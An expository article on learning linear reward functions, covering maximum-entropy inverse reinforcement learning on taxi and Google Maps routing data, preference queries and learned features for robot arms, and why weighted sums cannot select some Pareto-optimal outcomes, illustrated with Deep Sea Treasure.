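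On a road map the fitting problem is convex, so it has no false optima where the algorithm could get stuck. When actions have random outcomes, Ziebart and colleagues use an approximation. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that maximising the likelihood is generally not convex in this case. A related method remains convex. It finds the reward under which the expert's score, including a bonus for randomness, falls least short of the best policy's score. On a deterministic map the two methods give the same answer.

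### One gradient step

Suppose a driver makes ten trips, taking route A five times, route B four times and route C once. The routes' (speed, quiet) totals are (10, 2) for A, (7, 7) for B and (2, 10) for C, so the observed averages are (8, 4.8). When the weights are zero, each route has probability 1/3 and the expected totals are (6.33, 6.33). The gradient is the observed averages minus the expected totals, or (1.67, −1.53), and a step of 0.05 times the gradient gives weights of (0.083, −0.077).

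| | Observed | At the start | After one step | Best fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route A | 50% | 33% | 55% | 50% |
| Route B | 40% | 33% | 29% | 40% |
| Route C | 10% | 33% | 15% | 10% |
| Weight on speed | | 0 | 0.083 | 0.391 |
| Weight on quiet | | 0 | −0.077 | 0.190 |

The expected totals are now (7.89, 4.70), close to the observed ones, but the weights are still far from their final values, and the weight on quiet has the wrong sign. An engineer who stopped after this first round because the totals nearly matched would conclude that the driver dislikes quiet. The remaining gradient, (0.11, 0.10), raises both weights slowly, and steps of this size take a few hundred rounds to reach the best fit.

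In the best fit, speed has 67% of the total weight. Route A is therefore the best route for this driver, and the model treats the trips on B and C as noise. Those trips make a precise estimate possible. For a driver who always takes B, there is no best fit, because the likelihood keeps rising as the two weights grow together in any ratio that makes B the best route. The estimate also depends on the assumption that choices of a worse route become exponentially rarer as the driver loses more reward by making them.

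### Twenty-five taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues collected GPS traces from 25 Yellow Cab drivers over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to a map with over 300,000 road segments and split them into about 13,000 trips. They discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, then fitted the model to a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 for testing.

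They described each path by 22 numbers: the miles driven on each type of road, in each speed class and on roads with each number of lanes, and counts of five kinds of transition, from going straight on to a hard right. They assumed that the weights were the same for every destination, and fitted one w to the trips of all 25 drivers together. To save time, they compared each observed path with a fixed set of reasonably good alternatives instead of every possible path.

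There were three baselines. The first picks the fastest route given road speeds. The second, maximum margin planning, searches for weights under which the observed path scores better than the alternatives by a margin. The third, an action-based model, sets the probability of each turn according to the cost of the best route after that turn. The researchers tested this model twice, once with its most likely path and once with the lowest-cost path under its weights.

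| Model | Average share of distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-based, most likely path | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Action-based, cheapest path | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% |

On the stricter measure, maximum entropy beat the fastest route by almost ten percentage points, but it beat the action-based weights by only about two, or some 165 trips. Its average log probability for the observed paths was −6.85, compared with −7.91 for the action-based weights, so a typical path was nearly three times as probable under maximum entropy.

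The action-based model has a known flaw that helps explain the gap. If three equally good paths lead to a destination and two of them begin with the same road, the model splits the probability evenly at the first junction, so the separate path gets 50% and the other two get 25% each. The split can be different on the way back, where the paths branch at different places. The maximum-entropy model gives each path a third of the probability in both directions.

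A model that assigns probabilities to whole routes can also predict where a driver is going. A taxi heading west is on an inefficient route to any eastern destination, so applying Bayes' theorem raises the probability of western ones. A companion paper, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (2008), also predicts a driver's next turn from the same kind of data.

All these tests score predicted routes and destinations. They are good evidence that a short list of road features predicts much of what taxi drivers do, but they don't show that the weights are right, since quite different weights can predict the same routes.

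### Weights as exchange rates

A fitted weight has meaning only relative to the other weights. If a driver's weight is −0.4 on a minute of travel and −0.1 on a left turn, the driver would travel up to 15 seconds longer to avoid one left turn. Ziebart and colleagues reported their weights this way, in seconds. They set the penalty for a mile of interstate to the time it takes at 65 miles per hour, about 55 seconds, and scaled the other penalties to match. Each additional road segment, for example, added 1.4 seconds, which penalises routes made up of many short roads.

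A change of *units* changes the weights but not the exchange rate. If the engineer records time in hours, the weight on time becomes −24, but a left turn still counts the same as 15 extra seconds. The new units can still affect the fit if the algorithm favours small weights, as the one in the taxi study does.

Correlated features make the exchange rate uncertain. In the taxi data, every segment belongs to one road type, one speed class and one lane class, so the miles by road type add up to the same total as the miles by speed class. Adding 1 to every road-type weight and subtracting 1 from every speed weight therefore leaves the reward of every route unchanged. The weight inferred for a given road type depends partly on how the algorithm happened to divide the reward between these groups.

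Comparing one road type with another avoids that problem, but not the looser correlations. If all the fast roads in a city are interstates, and all the interstates are fast, an observer can't tell whether drivers like interstates or speed, even though the two explanations would predict different routes in a city with congested interstates. A feature's weight can also include the effect of something the engineer left out. If drivers avoid left turns because they have to wait for a gap in the traffic, and waiting isn't a feature, the weight on left turns will include their dislike of waiting.

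The length of w depends on how noisy the driver's choices are. Doubling both weights in the worked example changes the predicted shares from 50%, 40% and 10% to about 60%, 38% and 2%. A second driver with those shares might care twice as much about speed and quiet as the first, or care the same amount and be half as noisy, and the data would be identical either way. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the same equivalence, in which dividing all the features by a number R, and multiplying by R the parameter that controls how consistently a player chooses, gives exactly the same model. Most methods fix the noise level at 1, so the length of the fitted w measures consistency and strength of preference together and is a poor guide to which of two drivers cares more.

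Even when the noise level is known, the noise can be interpreted in more than one way. Economists usually explain it as small fluctuations in taste that the observer can't see, while researchers in inverse reinforcement learning describe an agent that values some randomness for its own sake. Kang proves that the two accounts, with suitably matched settings, imply the same distribution of behaviour, so no number of observed trips could show which is correct.

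### How precisely trips determine the weights

Even with the noise level fixed, two different weight vectors can give the same distribution over paths. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens exactly when the fitting loss, viewed as a surface over the space of weights, is completely flat in the direction that joins the two vectors. Adding 1 to the weight on climbing and subtracting 1 from the weight on descending changes the weights along one such flat direction. If the surface curves in every direction, the weights are unique.

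They also prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning typically gave a rate of only 1/√n. When each action has only one possible outcome and the expert behaves as the model assumes, no method can improve on the 1/n rate. The result is purely theoretical, and its error measure gives little importance to directions in which the surface is nearly flat.

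Suppose the driver in the worked example makes 100 trips, choosing each route in the same proportions as before. The standard errors are about 0.13 for the weight on speed and 0.11 for the weight on quiet, which are large compared with the estimates of 0.391 and 0.190. The difference between the weights has a standard error of only 0.04. The three routes differ a lot in how they trade speed against quiet but hardly at all in the sum of the two. Raising both weights equally would therefore hardly change the driver's choices, so the trips provide little information about the sum of the weights.

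An observer can fix this by watching the driver somewhere else. Suppose a second town has one road with totals of (9, 9) and another with (6, 6). The first is better for everyone who likes speed and quiet, but under the model this driver still takes the worse road on about 15% of trips, and the exact rate determines the sum of the weights. After 100 trips there, the standard errors fall to about 0.05 and 0.04. Another 100 trips in the first town would reduce them only to 0.09 and 0.08. This assumes that the driver is equally noisy in both towns.

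*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) develops this strategy for linear rewards. In each round, its method chooses an environment from a finite set and observes the expert there. It uses the curvature to measure how much information an environment provides.

### Routes at the scale of Google Maps

Researchers have since moved beyond a few hand-picked road features. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum in the maximum-entropy model with a neural network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes et al., 2023) applied several such models to a road network with 200 million states, training them on 110 million recorded trips. The final driving model matched 49.6% of test routes exactly, compared with 42.8% for the existing baseline, which used travel time and hand-tuned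 penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads.

The final reward is nonlinear, but the neural network contributes little. In nine test cities, with the group's best algorithm, a linear reward matched 45.5% of driving routes and a neural network matched 46.3%. A reward that gave each road segment its own adjustable number matched 49.3%, and adding the network raised this to 50.3%. The per-segment reward is still linear, with one 0-or-1 feature per segment and about 360 million weights worldwide. Most of the improvement over the simple linear model therefore came from adding features, and much less came from making the reward nonlinear.

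Those extra weights can't transfer to another city, because its segments are different. The segment-only reward also gave the true route a much lower probability, with an average log probability of −26.7, compared with −3.9 for the simple linear reward. A model can therefore be better at picking the single best route but much worse at describing how drivers vary around it. The engineers chose the noise level for the standard probabilistic methods by trying three settings.

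The noise model also made a difference. The group's algorithm treats drivers as random for a limited number of steps and assumes they follow the best route after that. Ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training took much less time than with full maximum entropy. The group suggests that people may weigh all the nearby options and only approximate the rest of the trip, but didn't test this explanation separately.

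The individual segment weights are easy to inspect, and some of the largest correct map errors rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, so the baseline sent drivers on a long, narrow detour. The model corrected this by learning a large positive reward for the gated segment. In Spokane, it learned a large negative reward for a segment that the map wrongly listed as drivable.

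## A robot taught by comparisons and the feature it lacks

The Pittsburgh taxi drivers made whatever trips their passengers paid for, and trips like these can leave some combinations of weights almost undetermined. An engineer who can ask questions doesn't have to wait for an informative trip. The engineer shows a person two trajectories, A and B, and asks which is better. Write Φ(A) for the feature totals of trajectory A. If the person prefers A and has a linear reward, then

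w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) > 0

The weights that make the left side zero form a plane through the origin (a line, if there are two features). The answer rules out every weight vector on one side of the plane.

### Three cuts

The routes are again A (10, 2), B (7, 7) and C (2, 10), with totals for speed and quiet, and the weights on these two features are w = (w₁, w₂). Before the engineer asks any questions, w can point in any direction. The engineer asks for a comparison of B and A, then of B and C, then of two invented routes with totals of (8, 5) and (6, 7).

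| Question | Answer | Difference in totals | Condition on the weights | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B or A? | B | (−3, 5) | 5w₂ > 3w₁ | 180° |
| B or C? | B | (5, −3) | 5w₁ > 3w₂ | 28° |
| (8, 5) or (6, 7)? | (8, 5) | (2, −2) | w₁ > w₂ | 14° |

If the weights sum to 1, the first two answers put the weight on speed between 0.375 and 0.625, which is as much as anyone could learn by watching the driver take route B. The third answer raises the lower limit to 0.5.

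With more features, the weights consistent with the answers form a cone with flat faces and its tip at the origin. Limiting each weight to the range from −1 to 1 reduces the cone to a polytope, the *feasible region*. A question is useful only if its plane passes through this region. After the three answers above, asking the driver to choose between (8, 5) and C would add no information, because every remaining w gives (8, 5) the higher reward.

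### Noisy answers

People make mistakes, and one wrong answer permanently removes the true weights from the feasible region. The usual remedy is to replace each cut with a Bradley–Terry likelihood. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) keep a probability distribution over w and, after each answer, multiply it by the probability that a person with weights w would have given that answer.

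Suppose the driver's weights are (0.3, 0.7), (0.5, 0.5) or (0.7, 0.3), each with probability one third. A driver with these weights would choose B over A with probability 0.93, 0.73 or 0.35, respectively. If the driver chooses B, the probabilities of the three candidates become 46%, 36% and 18%. A hard cut would have eliminated the third candidate, although a driver with those weights picks B about one time in three. If the driver gives the same answer three times, and the answers are independent, the third candidate's probability falls to 4%.

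Under the noisy model, the size of the difference between two trajectories matters as well as its direction. Differences of (1, −1) and (10, −10) divide the candidate weights in the same way, but they give different choice probabilities. With a difference of (1, −1), the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) give probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40 that the person chooses the faster option. With (10, −10), the probabilities are 0.98 and 0.02, so one answer nearly settles which of the two candidates is right.

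Researchers measure this as *information gain*, the expected reduction in uncertainty about w. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) explains that information gain is high when each candidate reward confidently predicts which option in a pair the person will choose, but different candidates predict different choices. Such pairs can be very odd. In a driving simulator, one pair selected this way showed a car that repeatedly crashes into another and a car that leaves the road and reverses. Katz and colleagues wanted answers about realistic driving, so they sampled two weight vectors that were both plausible and far apart, and showed people the best trajectory for each.

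### Questions from the shape of the region

Shi and Knox keep the hard cuts and use the geometry to choose each question. Their framework begins with a task described in ordinary language. The designer asks why each objective matters until only fundamental ones are left, so that avoiding tolls becomes minimising cost, and then finds measurable quantities to stand for them. Many of these quantities overlap because some cause others, so an algorithm uses an expert's causal diagram to pick the least burdensome set that accounts for all of them.

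The last step is to fit the weights. The algorithm computes a centre of the feasible region and chooses a question whose plane passes through it, so that either answer removes a substantial share of the region. One such centre is the *analytic centre*, the point that maximises the product of its distances to all the faces. In two dimensions the ideal cut halves the angle, as the third question in the table did. Four more halvings would narrow 14° to less than 1°.

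Such a question rarely matches a pair of recorded trajectories, so the algorithm makes up two lists of feature totals with the required difference. It can also round the numbers or scale up the difference to make the choice easier for a person.

The number of questions grows as n·log(nR/ε), where n is the number of features, R is the size of the initial region and ε is the permitted error. With ten features, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, this expression is about 70, which must be multiplied by an unspecified constant to get the number of questions. Making ε ten times smaller increases the expression by only a third.

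The work is purely theoretical and assumes that every answer is correct. Shi and Knox guarantee that the answers never conflict, since either answer to each question leaves part of the region. A wrong answer would therefore also leave a consistent region, but the true weights would not be in it.

### Imagined trajectories

In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) test made-up feature totals in practice. Their method is meant for tasks where trying out policies is slow or dangerous, such as setting pandemic lockdown rules. In the first stage, two copies of a language model, one playing a stakeholder and the other a facilitator, discuss the task and write a small set of features as Python functions. They also guess the range of each feature's total over a whole run.

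In the second stage, the method draws imagined trajectories at random from those ranges. One question might offer a choice between a low number of critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and a higher number under looser rules. The two options differ in at most two features, which the researchers expect will make them easier to compare.

The method has a version for noisy answers and one for exact answers. The exact version uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest values of w·(Φ(A) − Φ(B)) over the feasible region. If the two values have the same sign, the answer is already known and the question scores zero. Otherwise the score is the difference between them. In the driving example, where the weights sum to 1, the third question's values run from −0.5 to 0.5 after two answers, so it scores 1.

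The researchers tested the method on three simulated tasks (pandemic rules, insulin dosing and highway traffic), with two true rewards for each. They ranked 500 real trajectories by the learned reward and by the true one, then computed a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With 2,000 noisy answers, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.94 for the pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for the insulin rewards.

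Those scores are probably too favourable, because the training data contained information about the test. No human answered any questions. The true rewards apply to real events, not to imagined totals, so the researchers fitted a function of the feature totals to the true ranking of the 500 test trajectories and used it to generate the answers.

A second experiment avoids this problem by having a language model answer the questions from a written description of the objectives. For the insulin reward that puts health first, the learned reward scored 0.85 when the description was like one a careful person might write. A reward that the language model wrote directly from the same description scored 0.27. The comparisons didn't help on the more complicated traffic reward, where the learned reward scored about zero and the directly written one scored 0.27.

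When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the simulator's raw variables as features, the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44 on one insulin reward and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the other. They attribute the drop to the many irrelevant variables, which led the method to ask questions that revealed nothing about the objective.

### Rewards outside the span

Extra features waste questions, but a missing feature is worse because no weights can then produce the true reward. Suppose the true reward is w·φ + e, where e is the part that the features cannot represent. If e is at most 0.01 in size and γ is 0.99, the bound given earlier implies that e changes the value of any policy by at most 1. For comparison, the maximum value is 100 when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

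A comparison of two policies can be wrong by twice as much as the value of a single policy, because the error can raise one value and lower the other. An error of 2 in 100 is still small enough for Abbeel and Ng's guarantee to be useful.

If e can reach 0.5, however, each value can shift by 50 and the comparison by 100, which is the whole scale. The actual loss may be much smaller. A robot that loses 0.5 per step for carrying coffee over a laptop loses about 5 points if it spends ten steps there. But the bound is the same for this robot as for one that does badly all the time.

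The size of e also depends on the surroundings. If the laptop is always at the far end of the table, a feature for distance along the table can substitute for the missing laptop feature, and e is close to zero. Once somebody moves the laptop, e is large, and a robot using the old weights keeps the cup away from the wrong place.

Comparisons of real trajectories can expose a missing feature. If two paths have the same totals on every feature, a linear reward predicts that a person will choose each equally often, whatever the weights w. A person who always picks the same one must therefore care about something the features leave out. Questions made only of feature totals can't provide this evidence, because they never mention the laptop. The answers to Shi and Knox's questions also can never contradict each other, so they can't show that no weights fit.

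### A push that no weights explain

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, work with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee near a person. If the person dislikes the arm's path, they can push it. The robot spreads the push over the rest of its planned path and compares the new path's feature totals with the old path's. If the push raised the total for height, for example, the robot increases the weight on height.

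Suppose the person pushes the cup away from the laptop, but the robot has no feature for laptops. It will attribute the push to whichever known feature changed. If the arm also rose a little, the robot learns that the person prefers the cup held high, and may later carry it high over a laptop.

To catch such cases, the robot checks how efficient the push was. It computes the smallest push that would have produced the same totals on the known features, and sets its confidence in those features by

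confidence ∝ 1/(‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)

For example, a person pushes the arm 3 units up and 4 sideways, a push of length 5, and height is the only known feature. An upward push of 3 would have changed the height by the same amount. The difference between the squared lengths is 25 − 9 = 16, so most of the person's effort had no purpose that the robot can represent. A push of 3 units up and 0.5 sideways has a difference of 0.25, which gives 64 times the confidence. When the confidence falls below a threshold, the robot does not update its weights and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

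This confidence replaces the noise level that most methods fix at 1. A clumsy push can look like a purposeful one, so the threshold has to allow for ordinary clumsiness. The check can also fail to detect a missing feature. If lifting the arm is the quickest way to get it away from the laptop, the push is perfectly efficient for height, and the robot wrongly infers that the person meant to change the arm's height.

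### Teaching the feature

People find it hard to put a number on how strongly a feature is present in a state, so Bobu and colleagues ask them only to show states in order of strength. The person places the arm where the feature is strongest, directly above the laptop, and moves it steadily to where the feature is absent. The researchers call this movement a *feature trace*.

Each state in a trace should have a feature value at least as high as that of any later state, so a trace of 31 states, the average length in the experiments with the real arm, gives 465 ordered pairs. A neural network learns the feature from these pairs using the same logistic formula that the Bradley–Terry model applies to rewards. Training also pushes the feature values at the start of all traces towards one common value and those at the end towards another.

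The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, then uses the push it couldn't explain earlier to update the weights. The reward is still a weighted sum, but with the added feature it can represent more reward functions.

### Experiments with the arm

The first experiments tested whether the arm could use an expert's traces to learn six features, including the height above the table, the tilt of the cup and the distance from a laptop. The researchers compared each learned feature with the true one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from any trace. Four traces were enough for the table and laptop features. The hardest feature penalised passing over or between two objects. It needed more traces, and with ten the network learned only its general shape.

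Twelve volunteers then taught three features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse, which several found frustrating. The features they taught had much smaller errors than untrained networks. These errors did not differ significantly from those of the experts' features, although the researchers caution that this doesn't make the two sets equally good. All the volunteers had a technical background, and the instructions told them which feature to teach. It is an open question whether people can recognise and teach the feature behind their own push.

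To measure the effect on rewards, the researchers removed one relevant feature and left the robot with two others, one of them irrelevant. They compared their method with a neural network that was also given the two known features but learned the whole reward from demonstrations. With up to ten traces or demonstrations, the reward with the taught feature was always closer to the true one, even when volunteers taught the feature and the network learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

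The advantage was less reliable when the robot began with no features. When an expert taught each feature, the method did better than the network on rewards with two or three features, but the network eventually learned the one-feature reward. With the volunteers' features, the two methods did not differ significantly. A single rough feature among good ones still helps, but a reward built entirely from rough features combines all their errors. None of these tests measured how often the robot correctly detects a missing feature, a step that Bobu and colleagues adopted from earlier work.

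### Doing without a lesson

Katz and colleagues learned the extra feature from the comparisons themselves. Their simulated car had four hand-written features, for keeping to a lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. Each of 15 licensed drivers answered 100 questions. For each driver, the researchers trained a small neural network to supply a fifth feature, so that a weighted sum of all five would better predict the driver's answers. On 75 further questions, the fifth feature improved accuracy for 14 of the 15 drivers, by 2% to 21%. The exception was the driver whose answers the four original features already predicted best.

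This saves the person a lesson, but the result is harder to interpret. One driver's learned feature peaked sharply when the car pointed straight down the road, so it was at least partly a stricter version of the existing heading feature. The problem for this driver may have been the shape of the four original features rather than a missing one. Adding more learned features after the first brought little improvement.

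Mehta and Losey don't require features, because they expect a robot on a factory floor to meet tasks nobody planned for. They train neural networks to score a person's demonstrations and corrections above slightly deformed copies of them, so each piece of feedback provides many comparisons. In a simulation with six pieces of feedback per task, the networks did about as well as a linear method that had all the relevant features from the start.

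That looks like a better result for neural networks than the one on Bobu and colleagues' robot arm, but the tasks were simpler. The simulated person cared about only one feature in each task, wanting the cup either close to the table or away from the laptop. The network on the arm also worked when only one feature mattered, but it had trouble learning several features and their relative weights from the same few demonstrations.

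### Features that the teacher neglected

A robot can give the wrong weight to a feature on its list because the teacher paid no attention to that feature. A teacher showing a robot how to carry a mug may avoid the laptop but forget to stay clear of people. The robot may then infer that the teacher doesn't mind it carrying hot coffee close to people. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) calls such features *underspecified*.

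Merker and colleagues start from an earlier method that uses variation in the demonstrations to identify which features the teacher neglected, and a language model to identify irrelevant ones. Before the robot asks any questions, they edit the beliefs it formed from the demonstrations. They keep what the demonstrations revealed about the well-taught features, erase it for the neglected ones and hold the weights of irrelevant features near zero. Under the usual procedure, which skips this edit, the first few answers go towards correcting false beliefs. After the edit, most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, so choosing questions by information gain automatically targets them.

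In simulations with ten demonstrations and one or two neglected features, the edited beliefs led to 13.0% more reward than the standard method after five questions, and 11.3% more after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions. A wrong diagnosis erases the weight of a well-taught feature, and that good information is lost until new answers replace it.

The researchers also tried telling people what the robot was unsure about and asking them to focus on it. Twelve participants each answered ten questions per task, with and without this explanation and with and without the edited beliefs. Each change significantly improved the learned reward, and combining them helped more than the sum of their separate effects. Participants found the questions easier with an explanation, but did not significantly prefer having one. All four conditions used a correct diagnosis, which a robot in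 a real kitchen might not have.

Focusing on one feature also has a drawback. If people consider only the distance to a person, their answers show that they want more of it, but not how much closer to the laptop they would let the cup pass in exchange. In the simulations with one neglected feature, the reward learned with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot becomes more certain, but they have not yet tested when to do so. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, a trade-off the weights must represent.

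## A treasure-hunting gridworld and the trade-offs no weights select

Even with the right features and exactly known weights, a weighted sum can fail to select the outcome someone wants. Researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning usually demonstrate this with Deep Sea Treasure, a small gridworld that Vamplew and colleagues proposed in 2011. Cassimon, Eyckerman and colleagues (2021) describe its rules in *A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem*. A submarine starts in the top-left corner of a grid 10 squares wide and 11 deep, and moves one square at a time. Ten treasures lie on the seabed, and the farther ones are worth more. Each step lowers the time objective by 1, and the run ends when the submarine reaches a treasure.

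Moves always succeed and the submarine can reach only 60 squares, so it is easy to work out that the best outcomes are the shortest paths to the ten treasures. All ten paths are on the *Pareto front*, the set of outcomes that cannot be improved on one objective without loss on another, because the submarine must travel longer to reach a richer treasure.

### Ten treasures and two winners

Let the weight on treasure be w and the weight on time 1 − w. A dive then scores w × treasure − (1 − w) × steps. Dividing by w doesn't change the ranking, and gives

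treasure − c × steps, where c = (1 − w)/w

so the weights amount to a price c for each step. The table uses the original treasure values, as listed in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

| Steps | Treasure | Score at c = 6 | Score at c = 7 | Treasure needed to tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −5 | **−6** | – |
| 3 | 2 | −16 | −19 | 14.7 |
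| 5 | 3 | −27 | −32 | 28.3 |
| 7 | 5 | −37 | −44 | 42.0 |
| 8 | 8 | −40 | −48 | 48.8 |
| 9 | 16 | −38 | −47 | 55.7 |
| 13 | 24 | −54 | −67 | 83.0 |
| 14 | 50 | −34 | −48 | 89.8 |
| 17 | 74 | −28 | −45 | 110.3 |
| 19 | 124 | **10** | −9 | – |

The farthest treasure is worth 123 more than the nearest and takes 18 more steps, so the two tie when the penalty per step is 123/18 = 6.83, which corresponds to a weight of 0.128 on treasure. The farthest treasure is best when the penalty is lower, and the nearest is best when it is higher. The last column shows the value each of the other treasures would need to join the tie. All of them are worth much less than that, so none is best under any weights.

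The front bulges outwards in places. If the only treasures were those worth 8, 16 and 24, the 16 would have the highest weighted sum for any penalty per time step between 2 and 8. But with all the treasures available, at least one of the two ends of the front scores higher than every outcome between them, whatever the penalty.

*Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports that weights can select only two policies on the original map, and its experiments use a redrawn map where each of the ten treasures is best for about 10% of the weights. Other researchers keep the map and change the treasures to values between 0.7 and 23.7, which rise steeply at first and then level off. Every treasure is then best for some weights, although the eighth only ties for best. A good result on "Deep Sea Treasure" therefore reveals little about a method unless one knows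 which map and treasure values were used.

Cassimon and colleagues built a harder version, in which the submarine accelerates and fuel use is a third objective. Their exhaustive search took 33 hours on 28 processors and found 25 useful outcomes. Nine of them lie inside the convex hull of the others, so no choice of weights can select them.

### Corner weights

The three driving routes show the same effect with less arithmetic. Their (speed, quiet) totals were A (10, 2), B (7, 7) and C (2, 10). Suppose roadworks reduce B to (5, 5). Neither A nor C is better than B on both features, so B is still on the Pareto front. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on quiet, A is worth 2 + 8w and C is worth 10 − 8w. These two values average 6 for any w, so at least one of them is always 6 or more, while B is always worth 5.

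A *convex coverage set* contains a best route for every choice of weights. Before the roadworks, the smallest such set was A, B and C, and now it is A and C. Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, contrast this kind of set with a *Pareto coverage set*, which also serves users whose utility isn't a weighted sum, as long as they prefer more of each objective. If drivers have to choose one of the three routes, the Pareto coverage set still includes B.

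*Optimistic linear support*, an algorithm by Roijers and colleagues, finds a convex coverage set by solving a short series of ordinary single-reward problems. With B at its original (7, 7), the algorithm works like this.

1. Find the best policy for each feature alone. Speed alone gives A, and quiet alone gives C.
2. Plot the value of each known policy against w. Each plot is a straight line, and the upper edge of the lines is the best value found so far. It has a kink at w = 0.5, where A and C tie at 6. A kink of this kind is a *corner weight*.
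3. Find the best policy at the corner weight. Here it is B, with a value of 7, so B joins the list and the corners move to 0.375 and 0.625.
4. Keep testing corners until none of them produces an improvement. Nothing beats 7 at either new corner, so the list is complete.

Testing the corners is enough because the value of any missing policy is also a straight line. The upper edge is straight between corners and bends upwards at each one, so the missing policy's line rises furthest above it at a corner or at an end of the range. If no policy beats the known ones at those points, none does elsewhere in the range.

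The "optimistic" part is an upper limit on what each test could gain. The true best value is also a convex function of w, so between two weights where it is known exactly, it cannot rise above the straight line joining them. After step 1 the best value is 10 at both ends, so at 0.5 it can be at most 10, which is 4 more than the known value of 6. Once B is on the list, the same calculation gives a possible gain of at most 0.75 at each remaining corner. The algorithm tests the corner with the largest possible gain first, and a user who accepts a shortfall of up to 0.75 can stop after three runs.

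With B at (5, 5), the test at 0.5 finds no value above 6, and the algorithm stops with A and C. On Deep Sea Treasure it also stops after three runs, with the nearest and farthest treasures if it breaks ties in favour of shorter paths. A weighted sum can select only these two, so the algorithm misses eight of the ten outcomes on the Pareto front.

### What the coin flip gives a passenger

Defenders of linear weights can reply that the outcomes no weights select aren't worth having. A driver who flips a fair coin between A and C averages (6, 6), which beats B on both features. Random mixtures make the set of attainable averages convex, and in a convex set every Pareto-optimal point is best for some weights, though it may tie with others. Similarly, if the submarine goes for the farthest treasure on 59% of dives and the nearest on the rest, it averages 74 in treasure and 11.7 steps per dive,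 while the direct route to the treasure worth 74 takes 17 steps.

This is true of averages, but on any single trip the driver who flips a coin gets either (10, 2) or (2, 10). The worse of the two features is therefore always 2, whereas Route B guarantees 5.

| | Route B | Coin flip between A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Average totals | (5, 5) | (6, 6) |
| Smaller of the two averages | 5 | **6** |
| Average of the smaller total on each trip | **5** | 2 |

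The last two rows apply the same utility function, the smaller of the two totals, at different points in the calculation. Write R for the vector of discounted totals from one run and u for the utility function. Cassimon and colleagues give the two criteria as

utility of expected returns = u(E[R])

expected utility = E[u(R)]

The literature calls them the *scalarised expected return* and the *expected scalarised return*. If u is a weighted sum they are equal, so linear rewards never required a choice between them. If u favours balance, as the minimum does, randomness can only lower the expected utility, and the two criteria can disagree about which policy is better.

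Which criterion is right depends on who experiences the outcomes. Cassimon and colleagues give traffic lights as an example of the utility of expected returns, because a signal policy runs repeatedly and has to work well overall. Their example of expected utility is a search for a neural network design, where someone runs the search once and uses the result. A commuter who cares about the year's totals should be happy with the coin. A passenger who makes the trip once has good reason to prefer B, but no weights on speed and quiet will select it.

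### Goals that no single reward can rank

Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that, for a large class of goals, a designer cannot get around this with a more complicated reward, such as a nonlinear function of speed and quiet at each step. A *Markovian* reward depends only on the current state and action. Suppose a rule ranks policies by their expected discounted totals under k such rewards, R₁ to R_k. If any single Markovian reward produces the same ranking, then some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k does too. So if no weighted sum can express the goal, no other Markovian reward can. The theorem is the reinforcement learning counterpart of a result by the economist John Harsanyi about combining the preferences of a group.

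The routes show why a *max-min* goal, which ranks policies by their smaller expected total, fails the test. The smaller total is 2 for both A and C, so the goal ranks them equally. Any single reward that matches this ranking must give A and C the same value. It must also give the coin flip that value, because the coin flip's value is the average of theirs. But the coin flip's expected totals are (6, 6), so the max-min goal ranks it above both. The only exception is when one reward has the lowest total under every policy, because then the other rewards never affect the ranking.

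A *lexicographic* goal compares policies on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties. Suppose speed comes first and quiet second, and three policies have (speed, quiet) totals of X (5, 0), Y (5, 10) and Z (6, 0). The correct order is Z, then Y, then X. A reward with weights of 100 on speed and 1 on quiet ranks these three correctly, with values of 600, 510 and 500, but it misranks some mixtures of them. A policy that follows Z with 5% probability and X otherwise has expected totals of (5.05, 0). It should rank above Y because it is faster, but its value is only 505. A larger weight on speed would rank this mixture correctly, but a mixture with a small enough chance of Z would still rank below Y.

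Skalse and Abate show that two more kinds of goal fail except in degenerate cases: counting how many objectives reach a threshold, and maximising one objective subject to a minimum on another. Safety requirements often have the second form.

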